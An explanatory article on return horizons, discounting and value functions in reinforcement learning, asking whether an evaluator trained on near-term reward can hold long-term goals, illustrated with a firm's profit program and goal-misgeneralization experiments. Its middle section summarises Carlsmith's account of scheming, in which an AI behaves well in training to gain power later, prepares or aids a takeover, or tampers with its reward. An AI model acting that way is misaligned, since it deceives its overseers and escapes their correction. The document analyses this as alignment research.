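# Return horizon and goal scope: whether an evaluator that predicts near-term reward can hold long-term goals

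## Value functions, horizons and the question of goal scope

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward, a number its designers use to mark success. Many such programs contain a value function, a learned formula that takes in a description of the present situation and estimates the reward still to come. The designers decide how far ahead that estimate runs. Suppose such a program runs a firm, and its designers have trained the value function to predict only the next quarter's profit. An engineer then examines the trained function and finds that most of each score comes from an estimate of the firm's prospects over ten years, based on factors such as the strength of its patents and its standing with customers. Is the program's goal next quarter's profit or the firm's long-run success?

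There is a decent case for either answer. Events after the quarter ends can't make a prediction of quarterly profit right or wrong, so training never corrected the program for ignoring them. On the other hand, if the program picks whichever plan scores highest, and scores rise mostly with ten-year prospects, then it will pick plans that improve those prospects, which is roughly what people mean when they say that a manager cares about the long run. At issue is the program's goal scope: how far in the future the outcomes lie that a system will act to bring about for their own sake. The last four words matter. A program can guard the firm's reputation merely because a good reputation brings in sales next month, and its goal scope is then a month, however long reputations last. (Some researchers doubt that a trained network has any definite goal behind its pattern of choices; the view that it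 does goes by the name of goal realism.)

The program would usually behave the same way under either answer, because most things that help a firm over ten years don't hurt it this quarter. Its behaviour could differ if a competitor offered to pay five million in cash immediately for a patent, and selling would raise the quarter's profit but damage the firm's prospects. A perfect predictor of quarterly profit would score selling above refusing. The function that the engineer found might score it below, in which case the program would refuse the offer. That would be an error relative to its training target, though an observer who knew nothing about the training would call it far-sighted.

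### Returns, discounting and windows

The standard description of such a program divides time into steps. At each step the program receives the current state, which is the information about the situation that its choice can depend on, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. A step can last a millisecond or a year. For the firm, a step is a week and the reward is that week's profit.

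What the value function predicts is a return, a sum of future rewards. Usually the sum is a discounted one:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$ once more. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the return that the program can expect from there if it goes on following that policy:

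$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. It also sets how far ahead rewards still count, a distance called the return horizon.

A discounted sum has no last term, so the length of its horizon is a matter of convention. The usual measure is the sum of the weights, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, because a reward of 1 per step forever is worth the same as $1/(1-\gamma)$ such rewards without discounting. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this effective horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 50 steps away has weight $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the same reward has a weight of 0.61. For the firm, where each step is a week, the effective horizon at $\gamma = 0.9$ is a little under a quarter, and profit a year away has almost no weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon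 is about two years, still far short of ten, and profit 520 weeks away has a weight of only 0.005.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$ about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 37% lies beyond the hundredth. Other conventions define the horizon differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a half-life, the $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$ steps that hold half the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter convention, the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight, which is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the conventions compare as follows.

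| Discount factor | Effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Half-life | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | below $10^{-15}$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.61 |

Anyone who wants a real wall has to change the return. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, study value functions that predict reward over a fixed number of steps $h$. For a task that doesn't end sooner, their return is

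$$G_t^h = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

and everything after step $h$ has weight zero. The discount factor may now equal 1, since a sum of $h$ terms is finite anyway. The firm's program fits this form exactly, with $h = 13$ and $\gamma = 1$: add up the profit of the next thirteen weeks.

De Asis and colleagues also give a bound that connects the two kinds of return. If no reward is larger in size than $R_{max}$, then cutting a discounted return off at step $h$ changes the value by at most $\gamma^h R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $h = 50$, this bound is about 0.5% of the largest possible value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 61% at $\gamma = 0.99$. So for most purposes, a discounted return covers a window of fifty steps or fewer at $\gamma = 0.9$, but not at $\gamma = 0.99$.

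Changing the horizon alone can change what a program does. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two examples in which a program chooses between a left and a right branch. In the first, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 200 four steps later. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.4$, the 200 is worth 5.12 in present terms, so a program that maximizes the return goes left. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is worth 12.50, so the program goes right. In the second example, the left branch again gives 10, while the right branch gives nothing, then 50, then −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. The program goes right when $\gamma$ is between about 0.3 and 0.7 and left otherwise. With a very small $\gamma$ the gain of 50 hardly counts, and with a large one the later loss nearly cancels it. A longer horizon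 takes in later losses as well as later gains, so it can also favor the immediate reward.

A similar result holds for agents that can give up reward to gather information before they commit to a decision. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values reducing its uncertainty. Two of the three test tasks called for several observations before a decision. On these, the agent that values information did no better than the reward-only agent at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other, and the pattern was the same with no discounting. The paper attributes the lack of advantage at $\gamma = 0.9$ to heavy discounting, which shrinks the horizon below the number of observations the task needs and so makes both agents myopic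 in practice.

In the forks and the information-gathering tasks, the agents act on the discounted return itself, or on something close to it, so the horizon constrains them. The firm's program instead acts on a learned estimate of its return.

### Three lengths of time in one program

"Short-sighted" and "long-sighted" can refer to any of three lengths of time in a value function, which vary independently. In the firm's program, the return covers thirteen weeks, each training update uses one week of data, and the most influential features concern the next ten years.

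The one week needs explaining. It would be natural to think that a program has to wait thirteen weeks after each decision before it can correct a thirteen-week prediction. It can do that, but it doesn't have to. In temporal difference learning the program waits a single step, then takes the reward it has just received plus its own current estimate for the state it has landed in, and uses that total as a stand-in for the full return:

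$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves. When the program uses one estimate to correct another, researchers call it bootstrapping.

A corridor of five rooms shows how a one-step update can learn a long return. Suppose the only reward is 1, for leaving the fifth room, all estimates start at zero, and $\alpha = 1$. On the first walk through, only the fifth room's estimate changes, to 1. On the second walk, the fourth room's estimate becomes $\gamma$, because the room after it now has a value. On the third walk, the third room's estimate becomes $\gamma^2$. After five walks, the first room has its correct value, $\gamma^4$, though no update spanned more than one step.

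The fixed-window version works the same way, except that De Asis and colleagues keep a separate value function for every window from 1 up to the longest one wanted. The thirteen-week function learns from this week's profit plus the twelve-week function's estimate for next week's state. The twelve-week function uses the eleven-week function in the same way, and so on down to a window of zero, whose value is zero by definition. Subtracting the twelve-week estimate from the thirteen-week one gives the profit expected in the thirteenth week alone. Updates can also use more than one week of data. With a window of twelve weeks, updates that use one, four or twelve weeks of data require twelve, three or one value functions, respectively. All of these updates aim at the same twelve-week sum, so knowing that a system "learns from one step of feedback" doesn't tell us how far ahead it predicts.

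A feature is a number that describes the state and serves as an input to the value function. Its temporal reach is how far into the future the outcomes it concerns lie. A firm's cash in the bank has almost no temporal reach, while an estimate of what its patents will earn over a decade has a long one. Both are facts about the present in the sense that the program can compute them today from the information it has, so both can be inputs to a prediction about next quarter.

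In the simplest kind of value function the separation is visible on the page. De Asis and colleagues write the learned estimate for window $h$, in the linear case, as a weighted sum of features,

$$V^h(s) = \mathbf{w}^h \cdot \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features and $\mathbf{w}^h$ the list of weights. The window appears as a label on the weights. It doesn't appear on $\phi$ at all, and one list of features serves every window. Samiei and colleagues did something comparable by experiment. They trained agents to collect rewards scattered over a grid with ten discount factors, whose effective horizons ran from 2 steps through 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512 and then infinity. All ten had the same description of the state, namely the agent's position and the direction it faced. The best horizon turned out to be about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 when they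 lay further apart, with no change in the inputs. One could just as well go the other way, holding the window at thirteen weeks and swapping a feature about this month's stock for one about the market in ten years.

### What the horizon fixes

The horizon does determine which value is correct. Suppose two firms will each earn two million over the next thirteen weeks. In the fourteenth week, one loses its main customer and folds, while the other goes on to grow for a decade. Under a thirteen-week window, their correct values are identical. In general, two states with the same expected reward at every step inside the window have the same correct value, whatever follows. Under a discounted return, later rewards still count, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound above implies that rewards past the fiftieth step can barely change the value.

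So a value function that scores the growing firm above the doomed one is wrong by the only standard that training applies. If the data contain enough such pairs, and the features distinguish them from ordinary cases, training will tend to remove the difference in scores.

A short reward horizon does not restrict the inputs. The target is a single number per state, and the training error depends only on how close the weighted sum of the features is to that number, whether the features describe next week or the next decade. If firms with good long-run prospects also tend to have good quarters, a regression that predicts quarterly results can put heavy weight on long-run prospects and still predict well.

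The argument that the program cares about thirteen weeks because its window is thirteen weeks therefore lacks a premise. The program's goal would have to be the return that the value function is supposed to estimate, and not the estimate itself. The opposite argument, which infers a ten-year goal from ten-year features, also lacks a premise, that the program wants good prospects for their own sake and doesn't just read them as a sign of a good quarter. A meteorologist who predicts next week's rain from the temperature of the Pacific needn't care about the Pacific. The analogy is imperfect, because she can't change the ocean's temperature to get a nicer forecast, whereas the firm's program can choose plans that raise the score. But the mathematics of the return doesn't supply the missing premise for either argument.

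### Episodes, and why scheming requires a longer reach

The question bears on the worry that advanced AI might scheme. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for the AI itself or for other AIs. In his account, the AI must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about consequences after the current episode, and believe that earning reward now will serve those later ends by helping it or other AIs gain power. He gave a rough gut estimate of a 25% chance of scheming if developers use baseline methods to train a goal-directed AI, somewhat better than human level and aware of its situation, on varied long-horizon tasks.

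Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that the developers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which the action's actual consequences can affect the training updates, so that training can directly punish the AI for ignoring them. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can easily be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update in that run could depend on anything later.

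For scheming, the episode that matters is the incentivized one, and Carlsmith warns that developers can't infer its length from what they call an episode. His example is a repeated dilemma. Each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If training pushes the agent to do well only on the current day, it should learn to take the 1. Simple policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely when reward follows it, learn to do so. But in an experiment that Carlsmith describes, Krueger and colleagues found that a form of Q-learning, which keeps a running value for each action, sometimes learned to give, even though its designers had set it to ignore reward on later days. Of the five agents in the plots he reprints, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time.

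Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that the value for giving is an average over past days, and an agent that gives often also often wakes up to a gift from the day before. The average for giving therefore includes those gifts, even though that day's giving didn't cause them. The return horizon was nominally one day, but training produced behaviour that benefits the agent over two days.

Selection on top of ordinary training can lengthen the episode too. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. Any agent that can trade early losses for a better final game has an advantage, whatever the update rule within each game. The firm could unintentionally create some pressure towards a one-year horizon if it trained several copies of its program on quarterly profit but each January kept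 only the copy with the best annual accounts.

The return horizon and the incentivized episode are therefore different quantities, even if they are often close. With bootstrapping, an update that the program makes after one week depends partly on a prediction about the next twelve. Carlsmith chooses not to count sensitivity to predicted consequences, so only consequences that have actually happened extend the episode. But the actual profits of those twelve weeks eventually affect later updates by correcting the estimates those updates rely on, just as the reward at the end of the corridor propagated back to the first room. On a fair reading, then, the firm's incentivized episode is about thirteen weeks rather than one. Carlsmith concedes that a precise definition "might get tricky". One commenter on the posted text called the concept confused, but allowed that the damage might be small because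 some outcomes that Carlsmith rules out by definition would become merely rare.

Scheming requires goals that extend past the episode because the plan takes effort now and its benefits come later. Carlsmith compares a schemer with an AI that cares only about its reward on the current episode. If no AI could seize power for at least six months, and the episode is shorter than that, this AI has no reason to prepare a takeover or help with one, since all the benefit would arrive after the episode ends. It would report other AIs' takeover plans if humans would reward it for doing so. It may still be dishonest, or try to tamper with the reward process, if that increases its reward within the episode, and a very long episode gives it more room to do so. An AI whose goal extends over years can behave well for months to get a later chance at power, and its behaviour during those months would look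 like success to an observer.

Training doesn't directly push an AI towards a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode, because consequences after the episode can't affect the updates. It also penalizes an AI for giving up reward within the episode to gain something beyond it. But training can fail to rule out such a goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour within the ten minutes, the reward can't distinguish between them.

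Developers will also have practical reasons to want long-term goals from short training. Carlsmith points out that a company that wants an AI to maximize profit over a year doesn't have time to train it on many year-long attempts. He suggests that training on shorter tasks might lower the risk of scheming, and suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. The reason he finds most concrete is that an AI with long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and builds better models of them, and a long-term goal could then attach to those models. Because this reason concerns what the AI has learned to represent, it would also apply, perhaps less strongly, to a program with a thirteen-week window that has learned to describe its firm by where the firm will be in ten years.

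## How a short-window prediction comes to rest on long-run features

A program that predicts a firm's profit over the next thirteen weeks may come to describe the firm by where it will be in ten years, simply because that description improves the thirteen-week prediction. The program has only indirect evidence about the coming quarter, and firms with strong patents and loyal customers tend to have good quarters. A small regression shows how much weight such evidence gets and what removes that weight.

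### A regression with two inputs

Let $x_1$ be the firm's profit over the next quarter and $x_2$ its ten-year prospects. Scale both so that across the training states they have mean 0 and variance 1, and call their correlation $\rho$. The value function has to predict $x_1$. It sees the prospects directly. It can't see next quarter's profit, but it has a rough measurement of it, $m = x_1 + e$. Think of the order book, which tracks the coming quarter's profit with an error $e$ that has mean 0 and variance $s$ and is unrelated to anything else. The prediction is a weighted sum of the two inputs:

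$$V = w_m\, m + w_p\, x_2$$

Least squares picks the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. At that point the leftover error has no correlation with either input, because otherwise a small change in one weight would reduce it further. The measurement has variance $1+s$, and its covariances with $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and $\rho$, so the two conditions are

$$(1+s)\,w_m + \rho\, w_p = 1, \qquad \rho\, w_m + w_p = \rho$$

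and their solution is

$$w_m = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s-\rho^2}, \qquad w_p = \frac{s\rho}{1+s-\rho^2}.$$

If $\rho = 0.8$ and $s = 1$, the order book is half signal and half noise, and the weights are 0.59 on prospects and 0.26 on the order book. A one-unit increase in ten-year prospects therefore raises the score more than twice as much as a one-unit increase in the order book, even though the function only predicts the quarter. This weighting is correct. The mean squared error is 0.26 with both inputs, 0.36 with prospects alone, and 0.50 with the order book alone, so if the program could keep only one input, it should keep prospects.

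Now set $s = 0$, so that the order book gives next quarter's profit exactly. The weight on prospects drops to 0 and the weight on the measurement rises to 1, although prospects and profit are as correlated as before. In the other direction, as $s$ grows without limit, the weight on prospects climbs towards $\rho$ itself. The length of the window doesn't appear in either formula. It matters only through $\rho$ and $s$, that is, through how closely the long run tracks the window and how well the program can see into the window by other means. (Supplying the exact figure and checking whether prospects still move the score is therefore an informative test of any evaluator.)

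The weights have consequences once the program chooses between plans. Suppose that selling a patent would raise next quarter's profit by one unit, that the order book shows the rise, and that the sale would lower prospects by two units. The score falls by about 0.9, and a program that picks the higher score refuses to sell. In general it turns down any deal that costs more than

$$\frac{w_m}{w_p} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{s\rho}$$

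units of prospects per unit of profit, which here is 0.45. The refusal is an error by the standard of quarterly profit. It arises because the weights reflect how profit and prospects move together across the firms in the data, and a patent sale pushes them apart. (I.e. the program learns of the cash through the same noisy figure as the rest of its profit. If it had the agreed price as a separate and exact input, along with enough past sales to learn from, it would count the cash in full.)

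### When training removes the feature

Now suppose that prospects carry no information about near-term profit in half of the training states, which might be start-ups with valuable patents and hardly any sales yet. The correlation over the whole training set falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the weight on prospects falls to 0.22. The same calculation for other fractions of such states, with $s = 1$ throughout, gives the following results.

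| Share of states where prospects are independent of near profit | Overall correlation | Weight on prospects | Weight on the measurement | Fall in prospects that cancels a one-unit rise in measured profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| half | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| all | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | no fall is large enough |

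At one half, the patent sale comes out just ahead and the program accepts it. At 2%, almost nothing changes. The weight falls faster when prospects and quarters conflict than when they are independent. If good prospects went with bad quarters in half of the states, as strongly as they go with good quarters in the other half, the overall correlation and the weight would both be 0.

The weighted sum has to use the same weights for every firm, so adding the start-ups to the data raises its mean squared error on ordinary firms from 0.26 to 0.36. A neural network can avoid this if any other input distinguishes start-ups from established firms, because it can learn to ignore prospects for start-ups and keep the full weight of 0.59 for other firms. Conflicting data then remove the feature only where the conflicts occur, and an engineer who tested the network on start-ups alone would wrongly conclude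 that it had stopped using prospects.

All of this applies only to conflicts that occur during training. If nobody offers to buy a patent during training, misjudging such an offer never produces a prediction error, and the function will score the first offer with whatever weights it learned from ordinary quarters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this distinction precisely for programs trained on many levels of a game. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, which usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training on such a level, however often, does not push a program away from the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy does noticeably worse on the true goal.

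For the firm, the useful training cases are those where a long-run feature conflicts with the quarter's profit, and they all play out within a quarter. To learn that selling a patent raises the quarter's profit, the program needs data on some sales and the thirteen weeks after each, but not on how the firm fared ten years later. So short training can remove a long-run feature from a short-run score if it includes the right cases. But the program will also be used on kinds of deals that nobody thought to include.

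### What happened when the coin moved

The best-known experiments on this question come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The term in their title refers to an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them in pursuit of the wrong goal. Their definition has two parts: reward in the new setting is low, and the agent's path is better explained by the assumption that it is pursuing some goal than by the assumption that it is following a fixed rule. (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".)

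In the main experiment, an agent plays a video game called CoinRun. It starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The coin is the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

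In the terms of the regression, the coin is in plain view, so $s = 0$, and its position agrees perfectly with the end of the level, so $\rho = 1$. With those values, the formulas give $0/0$ for both weights. Any split of the weight between "coin" and "end of level" predicts reward equally well, so training error can't determine the split. Unlike the prospects in the firm's case, which got weight because they improved the prediction, the stand-in in CoinRun, the end of the level, added nothing to it. According to the paper, the learner came to rely on the stand-in because it was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the same of proxies generally, because they tend to involve simpler features or to be rewarded more often than the goal itself.

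The formulas also suggest that moving the coin in a few training levels could fix the problem. With $s = 0$ and any correlation below 1, the weight on the stand-in is exactly 0, so even a few such levels should be enough if training runs all the way to the optimum. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization "greatly improved" when the coin was randomly placed in 2% of training levels, and improved further with larger shares. In the regression with a noisy order book, the same 2% lowered the weight on prospects only from 0.59 to 0.57. The coin is visible, so the learner can use it instead of the stand-in, but a firm's program that has only a noisy order book still predicts better if it also uses prospects.

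Two details complicate the picture of an agent that simply wants to go right. Even with no moved coins in training, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some pull. And the training method used a critic, which is a value function that guides the policy while it learns. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. It gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So here is a value function whose entire training signal came from coins and whose output hardly depended on whether there was one. (The policy and its critic didn't settle on quite the same stand-in.)

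CoinRun supports the general claim that the features a value function scores by can diverge from the reward it predicts, but it doesn't test the effect of time. The discount factor was 0.999, an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, and the end wall is no further away than the coin. A second game in the same paper is closer to the example of the firm. The agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and gets reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chests, though half of the keys were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return. Similarly, a program that scores its firm heavily by patents might go on accumulating them after they had stopped contributing to any quarter's profit.

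Later work suggests that the 2% figure does not generalize very far. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the upper right, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built three maze games of their own and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the wrong goal persisted in two of the games until the share was around 10%. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent it, and much longer training changed the result only slightly.

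The gap between "any share will do" and "about 10%" comes from training that stops short of the optimum. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so if the share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$, its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, this policy can count as good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, but not that training will find it.

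Their remedy is to change the mix of levels during training. An automated adversary finds the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, which tend to be those where the proxy fails, and presents them more often. Results differed between the two games in which ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be of this kind. In one, a maze with the cheese usually in a corner, every version of the method worked at 1%. In the other, which again involved keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its estimate of the best achievable return was inaccurate. The strongest version, which computed that return exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested. But if the share is zero, the adversary has no such levels to present, unless it can also create them by editing existing ones. The method also requires a reward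 signal that is trustworthy in those rare levels. For the firm that seems a fair assumption, since accountants can work out the profit for a quarter with a patent sale as easily as for any other.

### Learners that cooperate with a future they ignore

A program can also act for later periods without any feature that refers to them. The repeated dilemma from Carlsmith's discussion of episodes comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, where an agent in effect plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on today's action and yesterday's:

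| | Defect today | Cooperate today |
|---|---|---|
| Defected yesterday | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated yesterday | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns half a point more today. Cooperating adds a full point to tomorrow's reward, but the researchers set the discount factor to 0, so tomorrow's reward doesn't count.

The Q-learning agent takes the action with the higher average reward so far, except that 10% of the time it picks at random. It can't observe what it did the day before. If yesterday's action were equally likely to be either one, the average for defecting would be 0 and the average for cooperating −1/2, and defection would win. But yesterday's action tends to match today's, which was Carlsmith's explanation for the cooperation. If they match a fraction $c$ of the time, the two averages are

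$$Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac{1}{2} - c, \qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = c - 1,$$

and they are equal at $c = 3/4$. Above that, cooperation looks better, even though switching to defection would gain half a point on any given day.

Three of the five runs plotted in the paper's main text cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. Of all 30 runs, ten ended up mostly cooperating. In those ten, the averages for cooperating and defecting were both about −0.07. Based on the payoff table, this means that about 93% of cooperative moves, but only about 43% of defections, followed a cooperative move. In the runs that learned to defect, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

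The result depends on how the runs were started, though. Carlsmith suspected that the researchers had given defection a low starting value, and the paper's appendix confirms this. They began each run with one invented memory, in which the agent lost half a point for defecting a second day in a row, and they set up the first day as if the agent had cooperated the day before. Without a start like this, the agent always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that the failure is common with this kind of learner.

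Yesterday's action is like the quarter's true profit in the regression. It drives the reward, but the learner can't observe it and so credits something correlated with it. If the agent could observe yesterday's action and kept a separate average for each row of the table, defection would come out half a point ahead in both, and the correlation would not affect the comparison. Breaking the correlation also works. Krueger and colleagues did this with a method they call context swapping, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the game so that the previous move in any copy belongs to a different learner. No run ended up mostly cooperating. Context swapping had roughly the same effect on the dilemma as the start-ups had on the regression. It did not help in their simulation of a news recommender, where the copies drifted apart and a learner moved between them faced different audiences.

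The same paper found cooperation when an outer process repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, even when it scored agents on a single day's rewards rather than on rewards over many days. The researchers think the correlation is again partly responsible, since an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating yesterday and is collecting the benefit.

It's hard to see how a cooperating Q-learner could have a goal about the next day. It stores only a record of the rewards each action has produced, and nothing in that record represents the next day. It would cooperate just as readily on the last day of the run, when no later self remains to benefit. Its cooperation helps the future only because of a regularity in the past. The firm's program is a better candidate for having a long-term goal, because it has a feature that concerns the distant future and its choices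 respond to changes in that feature.

### Features and forecasts learned for other purposes

In the regression, the program uses prospects because they help predict the quarter, but a feature can also be left over from an earlier task. Suppose a company trains a network to forecast which firms will survive a decade, and later needs a quarterly value function. It can get one with little extra training by keeping the old network unchanged and fitting a new output on top. The new output can't recover whatever the old network discarded about this month's orders, so $s$ is large and the weight on prospects is close to 0.8. A milder version of this happens inside a single agent. In the CoinRun experiments, the policy and the critic shared one network, so the training of each shaped the features available to the other.

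Reuse also makes a feature harder to remove. Conflicting quarterly data can push the new output's weight on prospects to zero, but if another output still uses the feature, the network will keep computing it, and later training could easily put it back to use.

Long-run forecasts can also be there by design. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by what tends to come after it, on the grounds that a value function should treat states alike when their successors are alike. The result is the successor representation. In the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, it has an entry for every pair of states,

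$$M^\pi(s,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{I}[s_{t+1}=\tilde s]\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the program is in state $\tilde s$ at that step and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary value function with visits in place of rewards, and temporal difference learning can learn it in the same way. In the corridor of five rooms, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first room's entry for the fifth is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

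The successor representation $M$ is attractive because it can be reused when the task changes. The value of a state is the sum of its entries in $M$, each multiplied by the reward in the corresponding state, so if the rewards change and the environment doesn't, the program keeps $M$ and relearns only the rewards. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) makes the general point that once the representation is known, predicting the discounted sum of any signal takes only the signal's expected immediate value in each state.

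When there are too many states to list, researchers count features instead and call these counts successor features. For the firm, one might be the discounted number of paying customers over the coming years, which is a direct measure of its prospects. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) recommends learning successor features first and then training the value function on top of them. This method doesn't require the two stages to use the same time horizon.

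It may seem odd to build a short prediction out of long ones, but the arithmetic is easy. A long-run value is the next reward plus the discounted long-run value of the next state. Rearranged, that gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1}\mid S_t=s] = v_\pi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v_\pi(S_{t+1})\mid S_t=s].$$

In the corridor, the long-run values from the fifth room back to the first are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. Subtracting 0.9 times the next room's value from each room's value gives 1 in the fifth room and 0 in the others, which is exactly the reward one step ahead. Both values in each subtraction include rewards all the way to the exit, but everything after the next step cancels.

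They don't cancel if an input is missing. Suppose the program has to predict the next reward from the current room's long-run value alone, using a straight line. The best fit gives 0.64 in the fifth room, 0.40 in the fourth, 0.18 in the third, and values slightly below zero in the first two. The true figure for the fourth room is 0. This one-step prediction rises steadily as the program approaches a reward several steps away, and a program that used it to choose rooms would head for the exit from anywhere in the corridor. So an engineer who finds long-run features among a value function's inputs still can't tell whether distant outcomes affect its score. To find out, the engineer would have to change the forecast of those outcomes, keep the near term the same, and see whether the score changed.

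Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended the idea beyond counting visits. Their general value function predicts the sum of any signal, under any policy, until any stopping condition, and none of these has to relate to the program's actual task. A program that plays a game to win can also predict how many moves are left, by treating each move as a reward of 1. Each prediction has its own horizon, as in their example of a racer's spouse, whose prediction stops when the racer gets home for dinner rather than when the race ends. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, report that they had earlier learned thousands of these predictions accurately, in real time, on a mobile robot.

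Sutton and colleagues judge a forecast's accuracy by how closely it matches the sum it is supposed to predict, which gives a long-run feature some protection. If the firm's program learns its ten-year forecast separately, from the firm's long-run record, a run of bad quarterly predictions will change the weight the forecast gets but not the forecast itself. What happens to firms years later keeps correcting that forecast, and so also changes the quarterly scores that depend on it. This makes Carlsmith's incentivized episode harder to measure in such a program, because events well outside the quarter have some influence on its training.

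The robot's forecasts could also refer to one another. One predictor might learn how near the robot is to an obstacle, defined as the chance of a bump within a few seconds of moving at random. Another could then learn whether following a wall to its end would leave the robot near an obstacle, using the first predictor's output as its final reward. The first forecast is then part of the second predictor's target. Because the program measures its errors against that target, conflicting data can't reduce the forecast's influence as they could if it were an input. Acting on such a target can go badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function that gave reward when success was only expected. The agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

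## Rewards that already judge the distant future

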